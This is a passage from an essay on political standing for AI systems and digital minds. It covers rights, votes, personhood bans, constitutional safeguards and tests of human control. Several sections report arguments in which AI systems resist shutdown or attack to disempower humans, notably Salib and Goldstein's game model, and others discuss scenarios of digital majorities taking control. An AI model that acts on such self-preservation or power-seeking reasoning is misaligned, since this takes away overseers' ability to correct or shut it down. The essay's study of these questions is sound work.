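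People could avoid most of these difficulties by making the handover revocable, but only if they remained able to revoke it. After 50 years of digital government, there might be no human who knew how to run a power grid or draft a budget, and the digital minds might control the army. Humans would need to keep some of those skills and a way to enforce their decision. They could, for example, take the government back for one month every five years, even if nothing had gone wrong. If essential services kept running, they would know that they had still only delegated power. If the digital minds refused to step aside, people would learn that the handover had become permanent, though perhaps too late to do anything about it.

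## Political standing for AI systems: private rights, votes and bans on personhood

People could admit Ada, the adopted machine, to their society without letting her generation govern it. Political standing comes in degrees. A company can own land but can't vote in a general election, and a child can inherit a house but needs an adult to manage it.

### Six steps from protection to office

The table arranges the forms of standing that an AI system might have, from weakest to strongest.

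| Step | What the AI system would have | Who has it today |
|---|---|---|
| Protection from cruelty | Laws that punish people who mistreat it | Dogs |
| A guardian | A human who goes to court on its behalf | Young children |
| Contract and property | The power to make binding deals, keep what it earns and sue people who harm it | Companies |
| A consultative voice | A right to a hearing before the government decides | Trade unions, in some countries |
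| The vote | A share in choosing the government | Adult citizens |
| Office | The power to make decisions that bind others | Ministers and judges |

The steps don't always come in this order. A town can hire a manager who lives elsewhere and has no vote there. Similarly, an AI system without a vote could run a department, and human voters could dismiss it. Humans might keep more control this way than if millions of AI systems could vote.

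Philosophers who worry that AI systems might suffer usually ask only for the first step toward political standing. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) go further and argue for rights to make contracts and own property, to protect humans rather than for the machines' welfare. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) consider the vote and look for ways to grant it without giving digital minds control of everything.

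The Pro-Human AI Declaration and several American states would deny AI systems legal personhood. Without it, AI systems could not make contracts or own property, and in practice they could not vote. The law could still protect them from cruelty, as it does dogs, which are not legal persons.

### Why an AI system might attack, and what trade would change

Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, consider AI systems, conscious or not, that have goals humans don't share, can predict how humans will react, and are moderately powerful. They call a system moderately powerful if it has some chance of escaping human control but would still lose something in a war with humans.

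The law now treats an AI system as the property of the company that owns it. If the system's goals overlap with the company's by 40%, and a replacement's would overlap by 80%, the company has good reason to switch the system off. The system has good reason to resist, because it can't pursue its goals once it is off. The company gets the benefit of the shutdown, but everyone else shares the danger, because a system that fought back might attack anyone likely to side with the company.

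Salib and Goldstein model this as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". Each can either attack, which means trying to permanently disempower the other, or leave the other alone.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, the AIs get 1,000 by attacking and nothing by staying peaceful. If humans stay peaceful, the AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by staying peaceful. The payoffs for humans are symmetrical, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each if both had stayed peaceful. These payoffs are based on the assumptions that striking first is an advantage and that a war between two prepared sides destroys more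 than a surprise attack does.

Threatening an AI system with punishment wouldn't help, because a system that already expects to be deleted has little left to lose. A right not to be deleted might help a little. Suppose humans may no longer delete AIs but can still make them work almost entirely for human purposes, with a payoff of 1,500 for the AIs and 3,500 for humans. The AIs obey because they would get only 1,000 from a war, and humans keep exploiting them because humans would get only 3,000 from leaving the AIs alone.

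But this peace depends on the particular payoffs. If a surprise attack is worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, humans must still hand over at least 1,000 to make obedience worthwhile for the AIs, which leaves humans with at most 2,999. Humans would do better by leaving the AIs alone, but that would tempt the AIs to attack. Every protection of this kind also comes at humans' expense, so the AIs have reason to doubt that it will last.

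Contracts are different because both sides gain from them. Humans and AIs could make many small deals, such as trading computing time for a vaccine. If each deal is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 deals are worth 5,001 to each, slightly more than a successful attack. A single contract not to destroy each other wouldn't work, because after a breach there might be no court to enforce it. The AIs also need property rights, so that their owner can't confiscate what they earn, and the right to sue for damage, so that humans can't extract better terms by threatening to smash them.

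Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting, the practice of counting later gains for less than immediate ones. They say that including it would generally just increase the number of deals needed. But if the discount is large enough, no number of deals is enough. If each deal is worth 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series starting at 3 is worth only 3,000 (3 ÷ 0.001), and attacking is still better. With billions of deals a year, the discount on each would be tiny, so the argument may survive. It is weaker for an AI system that strongly prefers immediate gains or expects humans to switch it off soon.

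Even with trade, both sides could still end up attacking. A side that expects an attack should attack first, because a payoff of 1,000 is better than nothing. Salib and Goldstein think a law granting rights would help here too, as a public sign that humans mean to cooperate.

### What humans would have to sell

All this assumes that humans can offer AI systems something worth having. Salib and Goldstein appeal to comparative advantage, the principle that you can gain by hiring someone who is worse at a job than you are. A lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour could do her own taxes in half an hour, but that would cost her $500 in lost work. She saves money by paying an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long.

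An AI system short of computer chips might likewise hire humans to look after its servers so that it could save its chips for more valuable work. Humans don't need those chips to live, but they do need energy, and an AI system short of energy might prefer to take the power stations and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein accept that their scheme would fail in that case.

There is some evidence that trade discourages violence. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less conflict between the two groups. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. But Britain and Germany went to war in 1914 even though they were important trading partners. In all these cases, both sides were also human, and neither could copy itself or do all of the other's work.

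In the model, humans are one of two players and get a single payoff, but the owners of land and power stations might collect nearly all of it while everyone else got poorer. A group of humans could also side with an AI system against the rest, as in the coups that Davidson and colleagues describe.

### Whether property would buy political power

An AI system with a bank account could buy weapons and more computers and hire lobbyists. Salib and Goldstein admit that this could make matters worse if a moderately powerful system used its wealth to become so strong that it no longer needed human workers or had reason to avoid a war. But they argue that without rights such a system would attack anyway, so in the worst case rights only delay the conflict.

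The reply relies on their claim that conflict is nearly certain if AI systems have no rights. If the real chance of conflict were 10%, a delay that let the system grow much stronger could do more harm than good.

Salib and Goldstein also propose duties alongside the rights. AI systems would not be allowed to improve their own abilities without human oversight, or to invest in weapons or political influence. They might have to keep records of how they use computing power and share copies of their internal settings with regulators. The penalty for a breach would depend on how much the breach could help the system escape control, rather than on any harm already done. Such penalties are possible because AI systems would own property that could be taken away. Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems the right to reproduce, to improve themselves, or to have comprehensive privacy.

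A ban on buying political influence would stop donations and hired lobbyists, but an employer can influence a government without either. If AI systems owned most of the factories in a country and paid most of its taxes, a minister who wanted to raise those taxes would know that the owners could move production abroad, even if they never threatened to.

Salib and Goldstein use a similar fact to argue that AI systems could be secure without the vote. They point out that foreign companies can't vote either, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because the trade is too valuable to lose. This is a good reason to think AI systems' property would be safe, but it also suggests that human voters would feel unable to make some choices because they would lose too much trade.

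Salib and Goldstein make "no strong prediction" about giving AI systems the vote. If voting mainly decides who gets public money, giving AI systems the vote takes something from humans, who may not stick to the arrangement. If voting mainly protects people's other rights, AI systems might need it to prevent a later government from taxing away everything they own.

Their aim is to keep humans alive and safe. A world where AI systems own 99% of everything and trade peacefully with humans would meet that aim, but humans might have very little say in what happens next.

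### Minds with superhuman claims

Peaceful trade wouldn't settle how to divide public money or votes. Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiaries" for digital minds that matter morally at least as much as humans and get far more well-being from the same resources. The idea comes from Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary being that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that a theory based only on adding up happiness would require sacrificing everyone to it.

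They describe nine ways in which digital minds might become super-beneficiaries, including these:

- **Numbers.** Like uploads, a few such minds could become billions well within a human lifetime.
- **Cost of living.** If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, an official facing a shortage would have a strong reason to give it to the digital minds.
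- **Speed.** A mind that lives through thousands of years in one calendar year gains far more from another calendar year than a human does.
- **Pleasure.** A few moments in a fire can end an animal's chance of ever reproducing, but no single meal matters that much, so evolution may have made the worst pains stronger than the best pleasures. Designers could build minds without this imbalance.
- **Cheap wishes.** A mind might want only that at least fourteen stars exist.

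Not all of these features give digital minds a claim on a government. The mind that likes stars, for example, already has what it wants. Large numbers and low living costs matter on almost any view that gives digital minds moral weight, so they are harder to dismiss.

Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a universal basic income, an equal payment to everyone. If digital minds qualify and keep multiplying, the payment must fall towards the cost of running one, which may be too little to feed a human. Dividing the money according to how much good it does would be worse for humans, since a sum that supports a human for a day might support a digital mind for a year.

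Voting raises the same problem. If there were 83 billion digital minds, ten for every human, and each had one vote, humans would have about 9% of the votes. Shulman and Bostrom point out that ordinary democratic principles would entitle such a majority to political control, including over taxes and property. If humans let digital minds become that numerous, humans would have to either change those principles or accept being a small minority.

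One change would be to give humans a special privilege. States already favour their own citizens over foreigners who are poorer and just as deserving. But Shulman and Bostrom ask whether favouring humans over equally worthy minds would be like a doctrine of racial supremacy. A softer principle would favour members of our own communities. It could include some digital minds, because someone may have closer ties to an AI adviser she works with daily than to a human stranger on another continent.

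They prefer a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. In terms of total happiness, this is almost as good as giving the digital minds everything. It could also be very good for humans. If digital minds made the economy a million times larger, 0.01% of it would be a hundred times what the world produces now.

It is hard to keep the other side from taking the last 0.01%. Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement. Many people would object to engineering a child's loyalties before birth. Shulman and Bostrom answer that programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, since there may be no natural default. They add that programmers might be able to do this without causing the inner conflict an engineered child could suffer.

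That seems a fair defence of making digital minds kind to humans, but their kindness wouldn't give humans control. After the digital majority took over, humans would be rich beneficiaries who relied on its good character. Whoever designed that character would have made the last big decision on humanity's behalf, and the compromise doesn't specify who that should be.

### What experts expected in 2025

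In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 people in February and March 2025 when digital minds might exist and how many there might be. The group included 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 7 professional forecasters, and 20 philosophers, cognitive scientists and other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise.

The survey defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and counted only minds with at least roughly as much capacity for well-being as a typical human. The median participant put the probability that such minds are possible in principle at 90%. The median probabilities that someone would have created one were:

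| By the end of | Probability |
|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% |
| 2040 | 40% |
| 2050 | 50% |
| 2100 | 65% |

Participants expected the number of digital minds to grow quickly. If the first were a machine-learning system created by 2040, the median forecast was that within five years all digital minds together could have as much capacity for well-being as a billion humans. Each mind has at least about as much capacity as one human, so there would be at most roughly a billion of them. A billion digital minds with equal votes would make up about 11% of an electorate that included all 8.3 billion people alive today. Many governments would lose office if 11% of voters turned against them.

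Most participants expected many digital minds to claim consistently that they had experiences or deserved rights. They thought the public might moderately support basic protection from harm within a decade, but expected support for full civil rights to remain limited. If they are right, a very large population of digital minds could have only basic protection for years while asking for full civil rights.

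Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. They point to a larger survey of AI researchers, whose median respondent also gave even odds by 2050. This agreement is mildly reassuring, but there is no accepted test for experience in a machine, so both groups may be guessing.

### State laws against AI personhood

The Regulatory Review reports that by 29 June 2026, at least nine American state legislatures had introduced or passed measures against AI personhood or consciousness, and three of the measures had become law. The table combines its account of their progress with descriptions from Fox News and Straight Arrow News' *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight*.

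| State | Status at the end of June 2026 | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | Law since 2022 | Rules out personhood for nonhumans such as AI systems |
| North Dakota | Law since 2023 | Denies AI systems personhood |
| Utah | Law since 2024 | Forbids courts and government bodies to recognise AI systems, land, plants or bodies of water as persons |
| Oklahoma | Passed by the House in March 2026, 94 to 2 | Would deny AI systems personhood |
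| Ohio and Missouri | Pending | Would also declare AI systems non-sentient and bar them from marriage, property and company leadership |
| South Carolina, Tennessee and Washington | Pending | Would deny AI systems consciousness, personhood or moral status |

The stated purpose of the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* is "to declare artificial intelligence systems nonsentient" and to keep them from becoming legal persons. Strohacker (2025) explains in *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*, a summary for legislators, that AI systems also could not bear liability. Developers, manufacturers and owners would have to prioritise safety in designing them.

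The bill's definition of AI starts with machines and programs that can imitate human thinking, for instance by learning or solving problems. The legislators were probably thinking of chatbots, but an upload seems to fit that description too. If Maria's upload asked for her husband in Ohio, the law would treat her as unable to feel anything or to be his wife.

Cody Maynard, who sponsors Oklahoma's bill to ban AI personhood, argues that AI is a man-made tool that should have no more rights "than a hammer would", Straight Arrow News reports. Thaddeus Claggett, who sponsors Ohio's bill, says that a donkey that learned to speak would still not be human.

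Maynard may well be right about today's systems, but Salib and Goldstein's argument concerns machines that can do things a hammer can't, such as resist a person who wants to shut them down. Claggett's donkey is a weaker example. It shows that speech doesn't make an animal human, but legal persons, such as companies in Ohio, needn't be human. If a donkey could speak, keep promises and ask not to be beaten, people would also have good reason to reconsider how they treat donkeys.

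In News From The States, the directors of the Laboratory for the Future of Citizenship agree with Claggett about the donkey but object that the bill would settle by law whether beings made of metal and silicon can have feelings. They are right that this goes further than it needs to. A legislature can bar AI systems from owning property and make humans responsible for the damage the systems do without ruling on what the systems feel. Declaring them non-sentient would also weaken the case for laws against cruelty to them if evidence of suffering appeared later.

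A ban on AI personhood does not by itself stop anyone from building a system that might deserve rights, or limit how much power people give to AI systems. A government department could follow a system's advice in every case, which would give the system a great deal of influence even though it had no rights.

People could also use a company to get around a ban on AI personhood. A man in Utah, for example, could set up a company, appoint himself sole director, and do whatever an AI system tells him. The company is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts, sue and spend money on politics, and the AI system would direct it without being a legal person itself. Ohio's bill would bar the system from being a director, but it would be hard to prove that a human director never made his own decisions.

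If Salib and Goldstein are right, these bans could also be dangerous later, because they would rule out the contracts that might make peace worthwhile. For now the bans probably do little harm, since Salib and Goldstein think rights make hardly any difference for systems that humans can reliably control. But they warn that legal change is slow, and a state might need to repeal its ban quickly.

### Standing without a vote

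The simplest way to combine standing with human control is to give AI systems some rights but not the vote. They could have protection, guardians, property and perhaps a right to be heard, while human voters made the final decisions.

A guardian would be most useful for a system whose statements about itself are unreliable. Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey expected a minority of AI systems to claim experiences they didn't have, and a minority of digital minds to deny experiences they did have. A guardian could ask for an independent examination instead of taking the system's word. The guardian shouldn't be chosen by the company that owns the system, since that company might save money if nobody complained.

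Giving AI systems a consultative voice would reveal problems that humans might miss. The law could require a legislature to publish what AI systems told it and answer their main objections, as Welsh public bodies must answer the Future Generations Commissioner. The legislature would need to be careful, because a system that argued far better than any human could win most debates even without a vote. Human legislators could ask rival systems to check its claims, and could then decide without it present.

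This arrangement leaves humans with all the formal power, but their ability to use it would depend on how much the AI systems owned. A cap on the share of land, energy or companies that AI systems may hold would protect human control better than a ban on lobbying, but it would reduce the gains from trade that Salib and Goldstein count on.

### Reserved powers, separate chambers and capped votes

If AI systems do get the vote, a constitution could still protect the human share of control in several ways.

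A country that let AI systems vote could still reserve some matters for humans. In the United Kingdom, the Scottish Parliament runs schools and hospitals in Scotland, while Westminster keeps defence and foreign policy. A parliament elected by humans and AI systems could run most public services, while an assembly elected only by humans kept control of the armed forces, the power to shut down AI systems, the creation of new minds, and amendments to the constitution.

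Such a list works only if the human assembly can enforce it. If the joint parliament set the assembly's budget, it could leave the assembly without staff. If only AI engineers knew how to shut down an AI system, humans could vote to shut it down but could not enforce the decision. The assembly would therefore need its own income, its own experts and officials who obeyed it. It would also need the final say on whether a new issue belonged on the list. Otherwise, judges appointed by the other side could gradually shorten the list.

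Another possibility is to give humans and AI systems a chamber each and require both to approve every law. Humans could then block any new law they disliked. But control also requires being able to set new goals, and humans couldn't do that, or reverse an earlier law, without the AI chamber's agreement. Suppose that in 2060 both chambers let data centres take 30% of the electricity supply. If the human chamber wants to reduce this to 20% in 2070 and the AI chamber refuses, the figure stays at 30%.

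Laws could expire after ten years unless both chambers renewed them. Humans could then end the electricity deal by doing nothing, but the AI chamber could end a law that humans badly needed in the same way, such as the one that funds their pensions. Letting the human chamber repeal laws alone would protect human control better, but it would leave the AI chamber with little more than a right to help write them.

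A third arrangement gives AI systems a fixed share of the votes, however many of them there are. The City of London has a similar system, in which companies appoint voters for local elections and larger companies get fewer voters per employee. The size of the share is especially important because AI systems might all vote the same way. The table shows how many human votes they would then need in order to win.

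| AI systems' share of all votes | Share of human votes they need to reach 50% |
|---|---|
| 5% | 47.4% |
| 10% | 44.4% |
| 20% | 37.5% |
| 40% | 16.7% |

If AI systems held a fifth of the votes and all voted the same way, they could pass a measure that almost five in eight human voters opposed. Capping their share at 5% or 10% would let human majorities decide most votes. AI systems might also disagree with one another as much as people do, in which case even a 20% share would be fairly harmless.

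The cap becomes harder to defend as the number of digital minds grows. If 83 billion of them shared 20% of the votes, one human vote would count for as much as 40 of theirs. Digital minds could reasonably question this difference, which would exist because humans had written the constitution.

Protected shares also tend to last only as long as the larger group accepts them. Zimbabwe's constitution at independence in 1980 reserved 20 of the 100 seats in the lower house for white voters, a small minority that had ruled the country. Parliament abolished those seats in 1987. Few people outside that minority thought this unjust, and a digital majority might come to see no injustice in abolishing human privileges.

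Of these arrangements, reserved human powers seem the most compatible with human control, provided humans can use them in practice. They leave AI systems a real share in ordinary government, and they let humans take action as well as block it. Adding a modest cap would help keep the joint parliament from working against the human assembly.

### Excluding equals, and admitting them for good

Suppose that in 2070 a billion digital minds live under human law, and the constitution bars them from ever voting. They pay taxes, keep their promises and obey the courts, and the best available evidence suggests that they think and feel much as people do.

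Denying the digital minds a vote looks unjust for the same reasons as earlier exclusions. The law binds them, and they can understand and discuss it, but they have no say in it. A foreigner who moves to a new country often can't vote either, but she can usually apply for citizenship or go home, and the digital minds could do neither. If they differ from humans only in what they run on, it is hard to see why that difference should justify excluding them any more than sex or skin colour did.

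A defender of the ban could say that AI systems might not mind it. Salib and Goldstein point out that denying AI systems some human rights may not wrong them if they don't value what those rights protect. That could be true of privacy for a mind that has no secrets and wants none. The argument is less convincing for the vote, because someone may have designed the AI systems not to want it, just as a slave owner might have liked to breed people who enjoyed slavery.

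The better defence of denying AI systems the vote is that granting it by mistake may be permanent. If humans refuse in 2070 and the evidence improves, they can grant it in 2080. If they grant it and regret it, they would have to take it away from a billion AI voters, who would vote against the change, may have human allies, and may by then be a majority. Even if humans succeeded, they would be disenfranchising citizens, which is one of the worst things a democracy can do.

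This is a strong argument for caution about the first step, but it assumes that waiting harms no one. A digital mind might have a short life, because Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to replace old minds with newer versions very often. If a typical mind ran for one year, a ten-year delay would mean that nobody who was waiting in 2070 would ever vote, although their successors eventually could.

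Exclusion can also become hard to reverse. People get used to cheap labour without political rights, and those who profit from it will pay to keep it. Slavery in the United States lasted for generations after many of its defenders called it a temporary evil.

Humans could reduce both dangers by admitting digital minds in stages. They might start with local elections, cap digital minds at 5% of the vote, and let the human assembly raise the cap after each decade if nothing had gone wrong. Each increase would still be difficult to undo, but if the first stage proved a mistake, humans could still outvote the digital minds. The constitution would have to promise a real path to equality, because otherwise the stages would amount to permanent exclusion.

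If there were ten digital minds for every human, though, giving them full equality would eventually end human control under any rule that counts only humans as members of humanity. No voting system can give digital minds equal power and also guarantee that the outnumbered humans will prevail. As with uploads, people who want both justice and human control would have to limit how many digital minds anyone creates, and do so while humans still control that decision.

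## How each boundary changes which futures pass

Knowing how each choice would affect whether a future passes a human-control test helps people decide how many digital minds to create and which of them may vote. The other rules must stay fixed to isolate the effect of membership. Suppose every member has one vote, and a population has control if a majority of its members either made the decisions now in force or can remove whoever makes them.

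The table applies this test to the six futures. Each row includes everyone in the rows above and adds one group. "Depends" means the description of the future leaves out a fact needed to reach a verdict.

| Who counts as humanity | 1. Unenhanced voters correct AI | 2. Permanent rules | 3. Enhanced minority | 4. Upload majority | 5. Handover to digital minds | 6. Shared constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
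| Living unenhanced humans only | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Depends |
| Adding enhanced people | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Depends |
| Adding future generations | Pass | Fail | Fail | Fail | Fail | Depends |
| Adding uploads | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | Fail | Depends |
| Adding human-descended digital minds | Depends | Fail | Fail | Depends | Depends | Depends |
| Adding all AI systems that are moral agents | Depends | Fail | Fail | Depends | Depends | Depends |

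The verdicts assume that the first two rows cover only people alive at the transition, that every running copy of an upload counts as a member, and that the handover in the fifth future is permanent. They also assume that any group left out of a future's description is absent or small in that future, except for AI systems, which exist in all six.

### Where the verdicts change

The permanent rules of the second future pass in the first two rows because the members made those rules. The rules fail once future generations count. People born later did not make them and can't remove anyone who enforces them. After a few decades, these people are the majority. Their exclusion could last a very long time, since a constitution enforced by artificial general intelligence "could operate indefinitely", according to Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*.

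The second future passes in the first two rows only because the test leaves out the ability to reset goals, which Chin and colleagues also require. If the test included it, the founders would lose control as soon as the rules took effect, and the second future would fail in every row. The first two rows also have a problem about 120 years after the transition, when all their members will be dead and the test will have nobody's control to measure.

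The upload majority fails in the first three rows because outsiders outvote the members. It passes once uploads count as members, because the winning side is then a majority of the members. The biological humans lose the same votes and live just as well either way.

Adding human-descended digital minds changes three verdicts. In the first future, the AI systems that governments correct might be such minds. The future still passes if they are only tools. But if they are minds and there are ten of them for every human, the voters are only one in eleven members of humanity and rule the other ten, so the future that most people would probably consider the safest fails. The upload majority goes from pass to "depends" because AI minds without a vote might outnumber the uploads.

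The handover changes in the opposite direction, from fail to "depends", because the new rulers now count as part of humanity. It passes if the digital minds form a majority and govern themselves by voting. If a dozen of them rule over all the others, it fails for the same reason that rule by the enhanced minority does.

The last row changes no verdict, but it adds AI systems that learned by trial and error instead of from human culture, so the first and fourth futures may have many more members without a vote.

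Two columns have the same result in every row. The enhanced minority always fails because a small group is never a majority, no matter who else counts as humanity. The shared constitution always depends on its voting rules. Suppose it has ten AI voters for every human. With equal votes, it fails in the first row but passes in the last, provided the AI voters are moral agents. Those results reverse if an assembly elected only by humans has the final say. Requiring a majority of each group to approve every law would make it pass in both rows, though the two groups could deadlock.

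### Why a wider membership can help or hurt

As the list of members grows, the verdict on the upload-majority future changes from fail to pass, and then to "depends". Widening the membership therefore does not always move the verdict in the same direction. Two simpler sufficiency rules help explain why.

Under the first rule, control by any member is enough. Adding a group can never turn a pass into a fail, because a ruler who was already a member still is one. With the boundary in the first row, only the first two futures pass for certain. The third also passes if enhanced people are added, the fourth if uploads are, and the fifth if human-descended digital minds are. With the boundary in the last row, all six pass, as long as the AI voters in the sixth are moral agents. Adding future generations makes no difference, because they don't rule alone in any of the six futures.

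The second requires every group to share control. Adding a group can therefore never turn a fail into a pass, because any future that passes with the added group would also pass without it. The future with permanent rules passes when humanity includes only founders, but fails when it also includes future generations.

The upload majority, in which biological humans always lose, fails if only biological humans count and passes if only uploads count. If both groups count, it passes when any member's control is enough but fails when every group must share control. Two people could therefore agree to include everyone and still disagree about whether the same world passes.

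Under majority rule, the effect of counting another group as part of humanity depends mostly on how much power that group has. A powerful group tends to make the test easier to pass, and a large group without power makes it harder. This gives a government a reason to be generous about admitting its allies and strict about everyone else, so it shouldn't be the only judge of who counts.

People sometimes use "disempowerment" for failures that these rules treat very differently. The essay *Human empowerment in an AI society* separates three of them:

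- A few people take power from everyone else.
- Everyone loses power at once, as when countries are stuck in an arms race that none of them wants.
- Human culture and ideas stop shaping the future.

If any member's control is enough, a test misses the first failure. Bales uses this kind of definition for disenfranchisement, though he notes that a cruel dictator losing control of society differs from the loss of democratic control. The arms race fails under every sufficiency rule, and adding members doesn't change that, because nobody is in control.

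All of these tests could miss the third failure, because they check who makes decisions and not where people's wishes come from. Chin and colleagues describe how recommender systems and generative AI could become the main filter for the ideas that reach people, and so influence what humanity comes to want. The first future could pass even if its voters' opinions came largely from the AI systems they were supposed to correct. Widening the membership or changing the weight of votes would not reveal this.

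### Which disputes membership settles

Of the nine cases, future generations is the one where the result depends most clearly on who counts as a member. Permanent rules fail if later people must have power of their own, but good ones can pass if later people are only beneficiaries. The Welsh commissioner falls between the two, giving later people a voice but no power to stop a government from adopting such rules.

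Ord's definition of humanity is also a wide membership rule, since it includes any moral agents that humans give rise to. It has no weighting, sufficiency or admission rule, because he wrote it to identify disasters rather than to allocate power. Under this definition, a wise digital ruler could count as part of humanity, but that doesn't settle whether the ruler's control would be humanity's control.

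Calling human-descended digital minds heirs makes it possible for the fifth future to pass. Somebody still has to decide who may accept them on humanity's behalf, and what happens to people who refuse.

The dispute over the enhanced minority is almost entirely about how much of humanity must be in control. Hardly anyone denies that enhanced people are human, and counting them changes no verdict in the table. People who agree on exactly who counts as humanity can still disagree about the third future, which passes if one member in control is enough but fails if a majority is required.

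Membership settles only whether uploads count at all. How votes are weighted matters just as much, since giving each original one vote could put biological humans back in the majority. Admission matters too, because someone has to limit the copying. A commenter on *Ideas wanted*, a forum post about democracy among uploads, says that giving each copy a vote would create a huge artificial restriction on legal copying, and that one possible result is a huge majority of copies without a vote.

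Shulman and Bostrom suggest checking whether such a restriction is prejudiced by asking whether people would accept it for humans with the same abilities. If someone could put garden waste into a reactor and get a baby every few minutes, societies would probably limit births, perhaps by making parents deposit enough money to meet each child's needs. If humans could duplicate themselves, countries would probably change their constitutions so that nobody could win an election by paying for the most "voting-clones". This check is useful for the weighting and admission rules but less useful for membership, because it already assumes that the copies can be treated unfairly.

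Giving AI systems political standing raises the question of who counts as a member, but under the shared constitution, how much weight each member gets can decide the result even after everyone agrees on who belongs. Coherent extrapolated volition depends mainly on who is admitted. Yudkowsky starts with everyone alive and lets their idealised majority add or remove members, so the first list may matter less than the power to change it.

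The Future of Life Institute's declaration has a firm membership rule that excludes AI systems. It has no admission rule, and its call for democratic support is an incomplete sufficiency rule because it doesn't specify whose support counts. The EU's AI Act determines which people operate an oversight process, so it doesn't belong under any of the four headings. A country could comply with it fully under any answer to the other questions.

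One could object that a test shouldn't need an exact boundary, because no real group has one. Chin and colleagues give the example of mathematics, where a mathematics professor belongs to the field, but retired mathematicians and people who do mathematics in other departments may or may not. The field still sets itself goals and achieves them.

Not every borderline case needs to be decided in advance. A hundred uploads of uncertain status wouldn't change any verdict in the table unless they held unusual power. But a hundred billion would, and a group that can copy itself may grow that large within a few years. A vague rule for uploads is therefore tolerable only while somebody can still limit how many there are.

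### Law, declaration and definition on the same futures

The first future is compatible with most of the nine cases. Elected governments can comply with the AI Act, and the declaration's terms are much the same. This future fits Ord's definition if the voters don't waste it, and an idealised humanity might well choose it.

In the third future, a small enhanced group could comply with the AI Act's oversight rules, but the declaration rules out government by such a group because it lacks democratic support. Under Ord's definition, this future is not an existential catastrophe if the group is wise and leaves humanity's best prospects open.

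The declaration and Ord's definition differ most on the fifth future. The declaration forbids a permanent handover to digital minds, while Ord's definition can count their success as humanity's. The Act has no rule about who governs, but once its high-risk duties apply, even wise digital officials would violate the Act if they used an AI system to assess asylum claims without a human overseer.

The sixth future, in which AI systems vote, causes a similar split. The declaration rules it out because AI voters would need a legal standing that the declaration denies them. The American states that ban AI personhood would rule it out for the same reason. Ord's definition allows AI systems to vote, provided the future stays good. Shulman and Bostrom would accept a version that protected humans well.

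Extrapolated volition and Ord's definition are both more permissive about the second future than the declaration, which rejects permanent rules if AI systems enforce them. Under extrapolated volition, idealised humanity may adopt a bill of rights that nobody can later change. Under Ord's definition, permanent rules are not a catastrophe if life under them goes very well. The UN's declaration on future generations protects their needs and interests, so a government could argue that generous permanent rules comply with it.

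In the fourth future, the uploads have taken over from humans under the biological definition of humanity, but under Ord's definition they are humans, or close enough. Whether this future passes under the Pro-Human AI Declaration depends on whether an upload is an "AI system", a term the declaration doesn't define.

Much of this conflict arises because the documents address different questions. The Act covers who supervises a machine, the declaration covers who makes the decisions, and Ord writes about how much good the future can hold. A minister who cites the Act as proof that humans are in control and a philosopher who cites Ord to show that humanity survives a handover may both be reading their sources correctly, but neither has shown that the public has any say.

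### A founding population that can admit others

One fix is to start with a narrow list and let it grow. Everyone alive at the transition could have one vote, with a written procedure for admitting uploads or AI systems later. People would vote directly, so unlike extrapolated volition, this doesn't need a superintelligence to work out what they would want.

The danger is that a majority will admit its own supporters. Suppose a party has 55 of every 100 votes and admits 20 supporters. It now has 75 votes out of 120, or 62.5%. If it then admits 24 more, it has 99 out of 144, or about 69%, which is enough to amend a constitution that requires a two-thirds vote.

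If a country had required a two-thirds vote for admission from the start, the party would have failed at its first attempt. But the same rule would let 34% of voters keep out a billion digital minds with an excellent claim to admission. Making admission harder shifts the risk from the existing minority to the outsiders, and the founders will be tempted to do so because the outsiders have no vote.

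Chin and colleagues suggest that the slowness of bodies such as the United Nations may be an advantage when AI influences humanity's goals, because people have time to check whether a new goal benefits them. They compare this process with the spread of Christianity in third-century Rome. During the Plague of Cyprian, Christians nursed the sick while others often abandoned them, and more people joined after seeing the results.

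A trial period like this would be sensible for digital minds. A city could admit a few thousand and see how they vote. But benefit to the existing members is a poor test of whether someone deserves admission. Women did not have to show that their votes would be good for men. A founding population that admitted only useful newcomers would exclude a mind that was of no particular use to anyone, even if it was harmless and subject to the law.

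### Reporting several results

A second repair is to report several verdicts instead of one. The American government publishes six measures of unemployment, ranging from a narrow one to a broad one that includes people who have given up looking for work. Anyone proposing an irreversible decision about AI could likewise have to report whether it passes the test of human control for each of several populations.

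This would avoid some unnecessary arguments. The enhanced minority fails a majority test in all six rows, so people can reject it without first agreeing on whether an upload is human. Where the results differ, readers can see who would lose. A voter would learn much more about the fourth future from "passes if uploads count, fails for biological humans" than from either verdict alone.

The main drawback of listing several results is that people still have to decide which one to use. With unemployment, newspapers usually quote one rate, and politicians can quote another when it suits them. A government that wanted an upload majority would report the fourth row, while its opponents would report the first. Someone would have to choose the official figure, which amounts to choosing a membership rule.

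Requiring a future to pass in every row would avoid that choice, but it would probably block too much. Even the first future gets only "depends" in the last two rows, because nobody can yet prove that the AI systems being corrected have no claim to a share in control. Under this requirement, elected governments might have to stop correcting dangerous systems until philosophers agreed about machine minds.

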